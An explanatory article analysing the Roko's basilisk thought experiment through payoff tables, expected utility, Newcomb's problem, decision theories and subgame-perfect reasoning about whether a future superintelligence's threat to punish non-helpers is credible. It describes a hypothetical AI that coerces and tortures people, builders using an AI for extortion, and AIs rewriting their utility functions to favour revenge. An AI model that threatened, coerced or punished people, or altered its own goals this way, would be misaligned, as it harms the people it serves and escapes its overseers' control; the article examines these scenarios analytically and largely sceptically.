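# Roko's Basilisk and the Payoff Table for Helping to Build a Future AI

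## The thought experiment and the ideas needed to follow it

Roko's basilisk is a thought experiment about a possible future artificial intelligence and the people who live before it. The AI is superintelligent, meaning far more capable than humans, and would like to have come into existence as early as possible. To that end, it follows a rule of punishing everyone who knew it might come to exist and did not help create it. The punishment is usually torture, and some versions add a reward for those who helped. Anyone who hears of the idea therefore seems to face a choice between helping and refusing, and a simple payoff table seems to make helping the rational choice.

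A user called Roko posted the idea in July 2010 on LessWrong, a community blog about rationality, as an argument against building such an AI. The idea is named after the basilisk, a legendary reptile whose glance kills, because just hearing the argument would supposedly put a person in danger.

Hearing the argument would matter because the AI cannot reach back in time. Any influence it has on people alive today must come from their own forecasts of what it will do, and someone who has never thought of such an AI makes no forecast. LessWrong illustrates the point with Alice, who lives earlier, and Bob, a program that runs later. Bob's code makes him do things Alice likes if she left him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she did not. Alice has read the code, so she knows before Bob exists how he will respond, and if she is certain that he will exist one day, she seems to have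 a reason to pay. Roko thought the AI would single out people who had considered the argument, because they were more likely to be able to simulate its code in their heads, as Alice does with Bob's.

Most of the dispute about the basilisk depends on a few ideas from decision theory, the study of how to make good choices with incomplete information.

### Decision tables, dominance and expected utility

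A decision table has a row for each act the chooser could take and a column for each state. A state is a way the world might be that affects how the acts turn out, and the chooser does not know which state is the actual one. Each cell holds the outcome of one act in one state. A number in the cell, called the payoff or utility, measures how much the chooser wants that outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of someone planning a long walk who wonders whether to bring an umbrella.

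| | Rain (probability 0.6) | No rain (probability 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | dry, encumbered: 5 | dry, encumbered: 5 |
| Leave it at home | wet: 0 | dry, unencumbered: 10 |

The expected utility of an act is the sum of its payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5, and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. The sizes of the payoffs matter as well as their order. If being encumbered is worth 4, being wet 2, and being dry and unencumbered 8, the walker ranks the outcomes as before, but leaving the umbrella now has the higher expected utility, 4.4 compared with 4.

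An unlikely outcome can determine the best choice if it is bad enough. Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of a hungry person who finds a mushroom that has a 0.8 probability of being delicious and a 0.2 probability of being a deadly death cap. If a good meal has a utility of 1, death −100 and hunger −1, eating the mushroom has an expected utility of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−100) = −19.2. Going hungry has an expected utility of −1, so it is the better choice even though the mushroom is probably delicious.

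In some tables the chooser can compare two acts without calculating their expected utilities, because one act dominates the other. An act strictly dominates another if it is better in every state, and weakly dominates it if it is never worse and is better in at least one state. Neither umbrella act dominates the other, since each is better in one kind of weather. But if the umbrella were too light to notice, taking it would score 10 in any weather, while leaving it would score 0 in rain and 10 on dry days, so taking it would weakly dominate. If the umbrella also gave shade that raised the dry-day payoff to 11, taking it would strictly dominate. A strictly dominant act has the higher expected utility whatever probabilities the states have. A weakly dominant act does too, provided the states in which it is better have some probability above zero.

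All of this holds only if the act does not influence which state occurs. The walker meets this condition because carrying an umbrella does not affect the weather. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who concludes that studying is wasted effort whether he will pass or fail. He does not meet the condition, because studying makes passing more likely.

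### The prisoner's dilemma

Sometimes the unknown state is another person's choice. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose, without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. With the sums LessWrong uses, one player's table looks like this:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | $10 | $0 |
| Defect | $15 | $1 |

Defecting strictly dominates because it pays $15 rather than $10 if the other player cooperates, and $1 rather than nothing if the other player defects. The other player has the same table and reasons the same way, so both defect and each leaves with $1, though each could have had $10 if both had cooperated. These figures assume that neither player cares what the other gets. A payoff table has to include everything that matters to the chooser, so if a player cared as much about the other's winnings as about her own, her numbers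 would be different and defecting would no longer dominate.

If the other player is an exact copy of oneself, both will make the same move, and both know it, so the only possible results are $10 each or $1 each. LessWrong concludes that cooperating is the better choice. Yet the argument from dominance still seems to apply. The copy is in another room, nothing done in this room changes its move, and defecting pays more whichever move it makes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts the dominance argument in a version with psychological twins, because cooperating is good evidence that one's twin cooperates but does not cause the twin to do so.

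### Newcomb's problem

The same clash appears in a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The chooser may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A very reliable predictor has already forecast the choice and put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if it predicted one-boxing.

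| | The million is in the opaque box | The opaque box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Two-boxing strictly dominates one-boxing. Let *x* be the probability that the million is there. If *x* is the same whatever the chooser does, one-boxing is worth $1,000,000*x* and two-boxing is worth $1,000,000*x* + $1,000, which is $1,000 more for every value of *x*.

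But the chooser's act is evidence about the prediction. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* considers someone who is 95 per cent confident that the predictor got it right. If she one-boxes, the million is there with probability 0.95, so her expected payoff is 0.95 × 1,000,000 = 950,000. If she two-boxes, it is there with probability 0.05, so her expected payoff is 0.05 × 1,001,000 + 0.95 × 1,000 = 51,000. One-boxing now has a much higher expected payoff.

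Philosophers have argued over this for more than fifty years without agreeing. One-boxers point out that nearly everyone who took one box left with a million, while most people who took both left with a thousand. Two-boxers reply that this record doesn't show that taking one box makes people richer. Business-class passengers are richer than people in economy, but nobody gets rich by flying business class. Two-boxers also imagine a friend who can see into the opaque box and wants the chooser to do well. The friend will advise taking both boxes whether the opaque one is full or empty, so the chooser can act on the advice without hearing it. Some two-boxers don't appeal to dominance. In *Why Take Both Boxes?*, Spencer and Wells offer counterexamples to the principle that one should never choose a causally dominated act, and then defend two-boxing on other grounds.

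Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that the two puzzles are really one. Let each prisoner choose whether to take $1,000, and let each receive $1,000,000 if and only if the other prisoner leaves his thousand alone. Each then faces Newcomb's choice, with the other prisoner in the predictor's place, because a person who thinks as I do is a rough replica of me and a replica's choice is a way of predicting mine. (José Luis Bermúdez has disputed this, and Céspedes (2013), in *There are replicas and replicas*, defends Lewis.)

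On Lewis's account, the predictor can also be much less reliable than in the usual story. The two ways of calculating disagree whenever the chooser estimates the predictor's average reliability at more than (1 + *r*)/2, where *r* is the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million. With *r* = 0.001, that threshold is 50.05 per cent, barely better than chance. The prediction can come before, during or after the choice, so long as the chooser has no effect on it.

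### Causal, evidential and functional decision theory

The dispute over the boxes is about what a rational chooser should consider. Under causal decision theory, one should choose the act with the best effects. The choice of boxes does not affect the prediction, and one's own move does not affect the copy's, so a causal decision theorist takes both boxes and defects against the copy.

Under evidential decision theory, an agent should choose the act that would be the best news if the agent learned it was going to perform it. Learning that it will take a single box would be excellent news, because the million is then very probably there. An evidential decision theorist therefore takes one box and cooperates with the copy.

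Both camps multiply payoffs by probabilities and accept that the columns of a table must be independent of the rows, but they disagree about what independence means. According to *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, causal theorists require that the act have no causal influence on the state, while evidential theorists require that the act not change the probability of the state. Newcomb's table passes the causal test but fails the evidential one. Each camp accuses the other of a mistake similar to the student's.

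Functional decision theory is a more recent proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, and Soares in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). Under this theory, one should choose as if determining the output of one's decision procedure everywhere it is run or predicted. A good predictor has an accurate model of the chooser's procedure, so the model and the chooser will agree for the same reason that two working calculators agree about 6288 + 1048. The functional decision theorist therefore one-boxes and cooperates with the copy.

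Functional and evidential decision theory lead to the same choices in these two puzzles. Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish them with the smoking lesion problem, set in an imaginary world where smoking does not cause cancer. A lesion causes both a love of smoking and, 99 per cent of the time, a fatal cancer; people without it get the cancer 1 per cent of the time. Smoking is worth 1,000 and escaping the cancer is worth 1,000,000. On the standard version of evidential decision theory, one should refrain, because smoking would be evidence of having the lesion. Causal and functional decision theorists both smoke. For the functional theorist, the correlation gives no reason to abstain, because the lesion does not contain a model of anybody's reasoning.

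Causal decision theorists respond to the complaint that they get only $1,000 from Newcomb's predictor by saying that the problem rewards irrationality. They can also agree that it would have been wise to prepare. A causal decision theorist who met the predictor beforehand would gladly accept a binding commitment to take one box, because a commitment made before the prediction would cause the predictor to put the million in. This is precommitment, binding oneself in advance to an act that one may later have no reason to perform. A functional decision theorist claims not to need precommitment, because she takes one box anyway and a good predictor will foresee that she does.

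Roko wrote seven years before the paper on functional decision theory appeared and used an older, related theory, Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory. According to LessWrong, two players can cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, even across large distances in time, if both follow timeless decision theory and this is common knowledge between them. The cryptographer Wei Dai then developed updateless decision theory. In its most popular version, the chooser picks the best overall policy, a plan for what to do on each possible observation, instead of the best single act. In Roko's argument, the mechanism that lets such agents cooperate across time is used to make a threat.

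## The case for contributing

The table for the basilisk has two rows, because a person who has heard the argument can either contribute, which means helping to bring the AI about, or refuse. It has two columns, because either someone will eventually build the punishing AI or nobody will, and the person choosing does not know which. Four quantities are enough to fill it in. *A Game Theoretic Analysis of Roko's Basilisk* (2025), a short blog post, uses *c* for the cost of contributing, *R* for the contributors' reward, *P* for the refusers' punishment and *p* for the probability that the AI comes to exist. The post goes through the payoffs case by case. As a table they look like this:

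| | Someone builds the punishing AI (probability *p*) | Nobody ever builds it (probability 1 − *p*) |
|---|---|---|
| Contribute | *R* − *c* | −*c* |
| Refuse | −*P* | 0 |

A contributor incurs the cost *c* before anyone knows whether the AI will exist, so *c* appears in both of her cells. She also receives the reward if the AI comes to exist, but gets nothing back if it never does. A refuser incurs no cost, but she is punished if the AI comes to exist. If it never does, her payoff is 0, which is the baseline for the other three cells and represents her life as it would have gone if the question had never come up.

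Suppose contributing means a loss of 150 units, punishment means a loss of 1,000,000, there is no reward, and the AI has one chance in a thousand of ever existing. Nobody has measured any of these quantities, and only the relative sizes of the losses matter. The example leaves out a reward because Roko's original post offered contributors only escape from punishment, according to *Roko's basilisk* on RationalWiki, a sceptical online encyclopaedia.

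| | Built (0.001) | Never built (0.999) |
|---|---|---|
| Contribute | −150 | −150 |
| Refuse | −1,000,000 | 0 |

Contributing is better by 999,850 if the AI is built, and refusing is better by 150 if it is never built, so neither act dominates the other. Raising the punishment from a million to a trillion would not change this, because refusing is better by *c* in the never-built column whatever the values of *p*, *R* and *P*.

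The table differs from the prisoner's dilemma, although people sometimes confuse the two. A prisoner does better by defecting whichever move the other makes, whereas the better act in this table changes from one column to the other. On the discussion page of LessWrong's *Roko's Basilisk*, a commenter imagined a "grey" AI that rewards the people who built it and tortures those who envisioned it without building it, and suggested that this leads back to the prisoner's dilemma. Fire insurance is a closer comparison. A homeowner whose house never burns down would have been richer without the policy, but buying it may still have been sensible, though only because of how likely fires are and how much they destroy.

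### What would make contributing dominant

One way to restore dominance is to assume that contributing requires no sacrifice (*c* = 0). Contributing then yields *R* if the AI is built and 0 if it isn't, while refusing yields −*P* and 0. Contributing dominates only weakly, because the two acts tie if the AI is never built. It has the higher expected utility if there is any chance that the AI will exist.

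The supposition is strong, since *c* includes time, money, and whatever else the person could have done with them. Roko looked for a cheap way to contribute. According to *Roko's basilisk* on RationalWiki, he proposed buying a lottery ticket with a firm commitment to donate any winnings to AI research. He relied on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which reality branches and every possible outcome happens in some branch. Some version of the buyer would then win and donate the winnings, and the AI would count the bargain as kept. Even if all of that is right, the ticket has a price. If it costs 2 units, refusing is better by 2 in the never-built column, and dominance fails just as it did at 150.

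The work may also bring benefits of its own, such as a salary or the pleasure of solving hard problems. If these benefits, *b*, are worth 200, contributing has a payoff of 200 − 150 = 50 in both columns. Refusing has a payoff of −1,000,000 in one and 0 in the other, so contributing strictly dominates. The same is true whenever *b* is greater than *c*, provided that the benefits arrive whether or not the AI is built. A benefit that depends on the AI's existence, such as a cure it discovers, belongs in *R* and does not raise the payoff in the never-built column. The benefits must also exceed what the person would have got from her next-best occupation, because giving that up is part of the cost.

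Someone who meets these conditions would have enough reason to do the work even if she had never heard the basilisk argument, because she comes out 50 ahead in the column where there is no AI to reward or punish anybody. The threat makes refusing look worse, but it doesn't change her decision.

The remaining way is to assume that the AI will certainly be built. If *p* is 1, the never-built column drops out, and the choice is between −150 and −1,000,000. Some versions of the argument assume this without comment. In LessWrong's story of Alice and Bob, the threat works on an Alice who is certain that Bob will exist one day. RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk* calls the AI "hypothetical, but inevitable" in its summary of the core claim. TomR, a commenter on LessWrong, objected in October 2019 that he knew of no basis for thinking that the AI will certainly exist and that nobody can prevent it, or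 for assuming that careful programming could not deal with the problem.

The person must also be certain that the AI will have this particular rule. She may be sure that someone will build a superintelligence and still think it very likely that it will punish nobody, in which case refusing does her no harm. Near-certainty is not enough either. If the punishing AI has a probability of 0.99, refusing is a terrible gamble, but it is still better by 150 in the other column.

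In Roko's scenario, even an AI that is bound to exist has a reason to threaten people, because their help could make it exist sooner. RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk* explains that more than 150,000 people die every day and that a benevolent AI could save people like them, so each day's delay means deaths it could have prevented. A person can therefore be certain that the AI will exist and still believe that her help would hasten its arrival.

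### The expected-utility argument

Without dominance, the case for contributing has to weigh the two columns by their probabilities. The expected utility of each act is:

Contribute: *p*(*R* − *c*) + (1 − *p*)(−*c*) = *pR* − *c*

Refuse: *p*(−*P*) + (1 − *p*)(0) = −*pP*

The cost survives whole in the first line because the contributor pays it in both columns, and the two probabilities add up to 1. Contributing has the higher expected utility when *pR* − *c* is greater than −*pP*. Adding *pP* to both sides gives the condition that *A Game Theoretic Analysis of Roko's Basilisk* reaches:

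*p*(*R* + *P*) > *c*

The sum *R* + *P* is the difference between how the AI treats a contributor and how it treats a refuser. Multiplying by *p* discounts that difference for the chance that the AI never exists. If the result is more than the cost, contributing is the better bet.

In the running example, the expected punishment for refusing is 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000. Refusing therefore has an expected utility of −1,000 and contributing has one of −150, so contributing is better by 850. Because both figures are negative, on these numbers hearing the argument lowers a person's expected utility whichever option she chooses.

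The conclusion holds even if any one number changes by a fairly large amount. For each quantity, the table below gives the value at which the two acts tie, with the other quantities unchanged.

| Quantity | Value in the example | Value at which the acts tie |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the AI, *p* | 0.001 | 0.00015 |
| Punishment, *P* | 1,000,000 | 150,000 |
| Cost, *c* | 150 | 1,000 |

Roko's own estimate was higher than the one in the example. RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk* reproduces a later comment in which he regretted ever learning about these ideas and put the small probability involved at something like 1 in 500. At that probability, the expected punishment is 2,000.

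The same comparison applies to threats unrelated to the basilisk. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020), where AGI means artificial general intelligence, describes a victim who gives in because the expected cost of the punishment exceeds the resources demanded. In its example, the victim is an AI that wants only to maximise the number of paperclips. Someone who claims to control an infinitely large universe threatens a cosmic campaign against paperclips unless the AI hands over a tiny amount of resources. The AI would comply even if the probability that the threat is credible were only one in a trillion. The basilisk's inequality works the same way. At one chance in a trillion, a cost of 150 is worth accepting if the punishment is worse than 150 trillion, and the inequality doesn't limit how bad an imagined punishment can be.

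A cost of 150 is much smaller than what Roko had in mind. LessWrong's article *Roko's basilisk* quotes a passage from his post about an AI that punishes potential donors who knew about existential risks (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future) and gave less than all of their disposable income to reducing them. Suppose the person choosing values all of her disposable income at 20,000. The expected punishment is still 1,000, so refusing is better by 19,000. The running example supports only contributions of up to 1,000.

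She might consider giving 150 as a compromise. But if the AI accepts only full payment, her payoff is −150 if it never exists and −1,000,150 if it does. Refusing is better by 150 in both columns, so it strictly dominates a partial gift. Against an AI this demanding, the argument for giving something therefore becomes an argument for giving everything or nothing.

Roko also considered a relative standard, under which the AI might punish, for example, the less generous half of the people working to reduce these risks. How much a donor must give to be safe then depends on what everyone else gives. Each donor has a reason to give more than the median donor, so the amount needed rises as donors respond to the threat. In the running example, a donor should drop out once that amount passes 1,000. Roko noticed something similar, writing that a person could give even more to avoid punishment, but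 that thinking this way would make the AI still more likely to want to punish her.

All of these calculations count only what happens to the person choosing. *A Game Theoretic Analysis of Roko's Basilisk* concludes that the reasoning requires people to be remarkably selfish, because it ignores the enormous harm that the AI's existence would do to everyone else. A less selfish person would also subtract an amount *h* for her part in that harm, so the condition for contributing becomes *p*(*R* + *P*) > *c* + *h*. In the running example, refusing is better if *h* is above 850, which is less than a thousandth of the weight she gives to her own punishment.

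Concern for others can also be a reason to contribute. The AI in Roko's post was supposed to be benevolent apart from its treatment of people who held back, and many of his readers already believed that such an AI would save an enormous number of lives. For them *h* would be negative. But a reader who contributes to save those lives, like the engineer who enjoys her work, already has a reason to contribute and isn't motivated by the punishment.

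### Punishment from historical records

The payoff table requires only that the AI treat contributors and refusers differently, not that it punish simulated copies of people who may have died long before, as in the usual story. *A Game Theoretic Analysis of Roko's Basilisk* suggests a more ordinary way for an AI to treat the two groups differently. A powerful AI in, say, 2040 could search extensive historical records, work out who had supported its creation, and treat people accordingly. Like a court sentencing someone for an old crime, it could respond to past actions without having to affect the past.

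This reading removes some of the strangest assumptions. RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk* objects that accurately simulating a dead person would require an enormous amount of data that no longer exists. An AI that consults donation records and employment histories would not need that data. The person choosing also does not have to believe that a copy of her would be her.

But the records reading requires her to be alive when the AI arrives. A comment under *Explaining Roko's Basilisk*, a post on Freethought Blogs, points out that the story involves copies only because it presumes that the person will be dead by then; otherwise the AI could torture her directly. If *s* is the probability that she lives long enough, the condition for contributing becomes *ps*(*R* + *P*) > *c*. The case for contributing is therefore stronger for a student than for a pensioner. In the running example, an even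 chance of survival halves the expected punishment to 500, which still exceeds the cost. Refusing becomes the better act only if her chance of living to see the AI is below 15 per cent.

Records also contain mistakes. Suppose the AI misclassifies a fraction *e* of people, punishing some contributors and treating some refusers as contributors. Contributing is then better if *p*(1 − 2*e*)(*R* + *P*) > *c*. With an error rate of 10 per cent, the gap in expected punishment between the two acts shrinks from 1,000 to 800, and contributing is still better. The error rate would have to exceed 42.5 per cent, close to random guessing, before refusing became the better choice.

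A harder problem for the AI is finding out who knew about the basilisk. It is supposed to spare people who had never heard of it, but a bank statement that shows no donation does not distinguish them from people who refused. According to RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk*, some LessWrong posters took the threat seriously enough to try to work out how to erase the evidence of themselves, so that a future AI could not reconstruct a copy of them to torture. Against an AI that relies on records, hiding would be a third row in the table. If hiding reliably worked and lowered a person's payoff by 50, the payoff would be −50 in both columns. With no reward, hiding would strictly dominate contributing, which has a payoff of −150.

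The table favours contributing only if the AI punishes people who did nothing. In the blog analysis, the AI has an incentive to penalise people who opposed or neglected it. TomR's comments on LessWrong describe an AI that acts only against living opponents who might threaten it, which he thought would avoid the puzzle about punishing people for the past. But such an AI gives people a reason not to oppose it and no reason to contribute, because someone who stays out of the matter gets 0 in both columns.

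### Rewards without punishment

The inequality depends only on the sum of *R* and *P*, so a reward of 1,000,000 with no punishment gives the same result as a punishment of 1,000,000 with no reward. Setting *P* to zero gives the following table.

| | Built | Never built |
|---|---|---|
| Contribute | *R* − *c* | −*c* |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 |

Contributing now has the higher expected utility when *pR* > *c*. An investor reasons the same way about a risky company that will probably fail but might make its early backers rich. Contributing still doesn't dominate, because refusing is better by *c* if nobody builds the AI.

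The reward and the punishment favor contributing by the same amount, but they affect the person differently before she chooses. With one chance in a thousand of a reward of 1,000,000, refusing has an expected utility of 0 and contributing has an expected utility of 850. Hearing of the offer leaves her no worse off, because she can turn it down and carry on as before. With the punishment, refusing has an expected utility of −1,000 and contributing has an expected utility of −150. The gap is still 850, but both options are worse for her in expectation than never having heard of the threat.

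Without the punishment, the argument doesn't require the AI to have unusual motives. How people expect society to share out wealth after advanced AI arrives affects their reasons for acting now. If they expect the wealth to go to whoever owns the AI systems, they have a reason to acquire control of such systems, perhaps while neglecting safety. If they expect everyone alive to get an equal share, helping won't change their own share, so *R* is zero. If they expect shares to depend on how much good each person turns out to have done beforehand, they have a reason to do good, or at least to do things that will look good in retrospect.

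Rewards can distort behaviour as well. Suppose a selfish engineer expects a large reward if her own project succeeds and nothing if a rival's does. She will prefer a 6 per cent chance of success for her own project to an 8 per cent chance for the rival's, even if failure would be a disaster for everybody, as long as she values the prize more than the extra risk to herself. A rule that never gives anyone less than zero does little to discourage such gambles.

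### The premises

The inequality is simple algebra, and nobody disputes it. The case for contributing also depends on a number of claims about the world and about rational choice, which the table takes for granted:

1. There is a large enough chance that someone will build an AI with this particular rule, as opposed to a superintelligent AI of some other kind.
2. Once it exists, the AI will follow through on the punishment, although the choices it wanted to influence are in the past.
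3. The AI can tell who knew about it and who helped.
4. The punishment falls on the person choosing, or on a copy whose suffering she has reason to treat as her own.
5. The help she is able to give is enough to satisfy the AI.
6. Her choice does not affect whether anyone builds the AI.
7. No other possible AI would cancel the advantage by punishing contributors or rewarding refusers.
8. The payoffs include everything she cares about, including harm to other people.
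9. She ought to choose the act with the higher expected utility, even when the probabilities are tiny and the difference comes entirely from a threat.

*Explaining Roko's Basilisk* has a shorter list. It says the idea rests on at least four premises that are nearly unique to the LessWrong community, and later gives the number as about five. The post discusses maximising expected utility (the ninth premise above), the coming of a superintelligent AI that takes over the world (part of the first), the belief that your clones are you (the fourth), and timeless decision theory. Timeless decision theory supports the second premise, because it is supposed to explain why the AI would carry out a threat that can no longer achieve anything.

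That list explains well where the idea came from, but the payoff argument does not need all of it. Expected utility is standard in economics and philosophy, not peculiar to LessWrong. The belief about clones is unnecessary if the AI works from records and the person is still alive. The table does not use timeless decision theory, so the argument would work just as well with an AI that punished people out of spite. The argument does need the fifth to eighth premises, which a reader could easily miss and which have little to do with LessWrong's particular beliefs.

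The post also says the AI would punish only people who both knew about the basilisk and believed in it, because a threat cannot influence anyone else. A reader who rejects the argument would then have a payoff of 0 in both columns if she refused to contribute. RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk* describes a wider threat, in which knowing about the idea is enough to put someone at risk.

RationalWiki's list of assumptions is longer, and much of it divides the second, third and fourth premises into smaller steps. The AI must be able to deduce a very close copy of the person, it must have no better use for its resources than torturing that copy, and the copy's torture must feel to the person like her own. Another assumption is that a human brain can meaningfully model a superintelligence, which the article compares to an ant modelling a human. Switching to historical records does not fully remove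 this last difficulty, because the person still needs a reason to expect the AI to follow this rule rather than another.

The article argues that each condition added to its list makes the whole story less probable, even if the added detail makes it more convincing. In the running example, the extra conditions can change which act is better. Suppose that 0.001 is only the probability that someone builds an AI with the rule, and that the AI punishes nobody if the second, third or fourth premise fails. If each of these three premises has an even chance of being true, given the ones before it, the expected punishment falls from 1,000 to 125, and refusing becomes the better act. If each has a probability of 0.6, the expected punishment is 216, and contributing is better again.

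## The view that the AI would have no reason to punish

The most common objection to the basilisk is that the AI, once it exists, would have no reason to follow through on the punishment. Torturing the people who refused would use resources and could not turn any of them into contributors. LessWrong users raised this objection in response to Roko's post, and in 2014 Yudkowsky called it the most blatant obstacle to the idea. The inequality in *A Game Theoretic Analysis of Roko's Basilisk* has no term for this objection because it treats punishment as certain if the AI exists.

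### A game in two moves

The payoff table treats the AI as a feature of the world, like the weather in the umbrella example, but the objection treats it as a second player with its own preferences. The human first contributes or refuses. If she refuses, the AI then punishes or spares her. Let *V* be the value the AI gets from existing, *g* its gain from her help, and *k* the value it loses by punishing her. To keep the game simple, suppose that the AI will exist whatever she does and that it offers no reward.

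| What happens | Human's payoff | AI's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| She contributes | −*c* | *V* + *g* |
| She refuses and the AI punishes her | −*P* | *V* − *k* |
| She refuses and the AI spares her | 0 | *V* |

Game theorists solve a game like this backwards, starting from the last move. Once the human has refused, the AI gets *V* − *k* if it punishes her and *V* if it spares her, so it spares her. She can work this out in advance, so she expects −*c* from contributing and 0 from refusing, and she refuses. In the running example, she compares −150 with 0. The punishment of 1,000,000 doesn't affect her decision because she doesn't expect to receive it.

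Even an AI completely indifferent to human suffering would spare her, as long as *k* is above zero. Kindness would strengthen the objection, since a benevolent AI like the one in Roko's post would count her suffering as part of *k*. The size of *g* makes no difference, because the AI can't obtain her help by punishing her afterwards.

The AI would have no reason to punish even if other people had contributed out of fear. Their belief in the punishment produced their help, and the AI keeps that help whether or not it punishes anyone. As Yudkowsky pointed out, a blackmailing AI would much prefer to have people believe in the threat without using any resources to carry it out.

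The objection is weaker if *k* is very small. An AI with the resources of a whole planet might need almost none of them to punish a few thousand people, and even a slight motive could then be enough.

### Why the threat is not credible

The game has another solution if both players choose complete plans at the start. The AI's plan specifies what it will do if the human refuses. In each cell of the table below, the human's payoff comes first.

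| | AI plans to punish refusers | AI plans to spare refusers |
|---|---|---|
| Contribute | −*c*, *V* + *g* | −*c*, *V* + *g* |
| Refuse | −*P*, *V* − *k* | 0, *V* |

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of plans in which no player can do better by changing only their own plan. Refusing, together with a plan to spare refusers, is a Nash equilibrium. Contributing, together with a plan to punish refusers, is also one if *P* is greater than *c*. In this second equilibrium, the human would do worse by switching to refusal, because −*P* is worse than −*c*. The AI would gain nothing by switching to a plan to spare refusers, because nobody refuses and it gets *V* + *g* under either plan.

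The AI doesn't have to plan to punish every refuser. If it planned to punish only one in 5,000, the expected punishment in the running example would be 200, and the human would still do better to help and lose 150.

This equilibrium depends on a punishment that the AI would not choose to carry out after a refusal. The economist Reinhard Selten introduced a stricter test, subgame perfect equilibrium, to exclude such cases. According to *LLM Driven Processes to Foster Explainable AI* (2025), the players' strategies must form an equilibrium in every subgame, and backward induction is a way to find such strategies. A subgame is a part of the game that starts at one of the decisions and runs to the end. In the subgame that starts after a refusal, the AI's only choice is between punishing, for a payoff of *V* − *k*, and not punishing, for a payoff of *V*. Punishing is worse, so the plan to punish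 fails Selten's test, and game theorists call such a threat not credible.

The economist Thomas Schelling had already made this difficulty central to his account of threats in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). In his account, someone who makes a threat declares that he will do something he would plainly prefer not to do when the time comes. The threat can still work, but only if he gives up the freedom to back down and the other side sees that he has done so. He might sign a contract that penalises him for relenting, hand the decision to somebody else, or stake his reputation on carrying out the threat.

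A promise of reward faces the same problem. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, by James Miller, Roman Yampolskiy and Olle Häggström, describes a game in which Alice can play Nice or Mean and an AI is better off if she plays Nice. The AI's threat to punish Mean is not credible because punishing uses up resources, and its promise to reward Nice is not credible either, because the AI has already benefited once Alice has played Nice. A version of the basilisk that only rewards contributors therefore needs to explain why the AI would reward them.

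### Reasons an AI might punish anyway

One reply is that the AI's builders could program it to punish refusers, whether or not punishing did it any good. This makes the threat credible if the builders install the rule first and let people inspect it before they decide whether to help. The builders would be using one of Schelling's methods, which is to hand the decision to something that won't relent.

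If the builders only announce that they will install the rule later, the original problem returns. Once people have contributed, the builders have no reason to install the rule, because doing so takes work and brings in no further help. They would do best to persuade people that the rule was there and leave it out.

The finished AI also has to keep the rule. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström explain why an AI would normally keep its final goals, the things it values for their own sake. It would judge any proposed change to a goal by the goal it has now, and the change would usually look bad. A builder who made punishing refusers a final goal could therefore expect it to last. An AI that only had an instruction to punish them, and no goal that punishing served, might drop the instruction as a waste of resources.

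Either way, the threat comes from the builders. They are alive at the same time as their victims, can communicate with them, and want something from them, so this is ordinary extortion with an AI as the weapon. The person choosing has to estimate how likely a group of people is to do this and succeed, which is a question about human motives rather than about what a superintelligence would find rational.

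An AI might instead value retribution for its own sake. If punishing a refuser is worth *r* to it, its payoff from punishing becomes *V* − *k* + *r*, and it punishes whenever *r* is greater than *k*. The human foresees this and contributes if *P* is greater than *c*. The threat is now consistent with backward induction, so an AI with this preference would meet Selten's test.

The researcher Stephen Omohundro suggested in 2008 why an AI might acquire a taste for revenge. In a passage that Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström quote, he describes an AI that adds a term to its utility function (the measure of what it values) encouraging revenge even when revenge sets back its other goals. An opponent convinced that the AI has this term may decide not to attack. But the AI gains from the change only if the opponent learns of it before acting. An AI that adopted a taste for revenge against people who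 had refused to help build it decades earlier would deter none of them. It would have to get the taste by accident or from its builders instead, and an accidental taste for cruelty might not be directed at people who failed to donate.

A more practical motive for punishing is reputation. A shop that prosecutes every thief may spend more on a case than the stolen goods were worth, but doing so can deter other thieves. An AI might likewise punish past refusals to show other agents that it is serious. If the effect on its later dealings is worth more than *k*, punishing is in its interest, even though it can't change the past.

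It is hard to identify anyone whose behaviour the AI would still need to influence. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström argue that an AI which rapidly became the most powerful agent in its environment would not need to worry about how others treated it. But they suggest that such an AI might expect to meet equally powerful agents from elsewhere in the universe one day, and that its treatment of life on Earth could be a useful signal to them of what it values.

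Torture might not send a helpful signal. An agent looking for an ally would learn that this AI punishes people for ignoring a threat it never sent, even though they broke no agreement with it. The agent might become more obedient, or it might join a coalition against the AI. Self-modification also weakens the motive to punish. The same three authors point out that an AI that can rewrite its own utility function can win back trust after breaking its word, so it has less to lose from a bad reputation, and others will rely on that reputation less.

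Reputation can also stop being a reason to punish if everyone knows how many encounters remain. In the last encounter, the AI has nobody left to impress, so it has no reason to punish. Everyone can foresee this, so punishing in the second-to-last encounter would impress nobody either, and the same reasoning applies back to the first. Selten called this result the chain-store paradox in 1978, because he found the logic sound but did not expect a real chain store facing a series of competitors to follow it. The reasoning can fail if the other agents suspect that the AI enjoys punishing, because the AI then has a reason to encourage that suspicion by punishing.

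The remaining reply is that the AI could precommit to punishing. In his post, Roko wrote that the AI "may have precommitted to punish" potential donors who gave too little. A precommitment made before the human chooses would solve the problem, as it does for a causal decision theorist who can commit to one-boxing before Newcomb's predictor makes its prediction. But the AI doesn't exist when the human chooses. By the time it can bind itself, the human has already chosen, so it would only be committing to lose *k* with no benefit.

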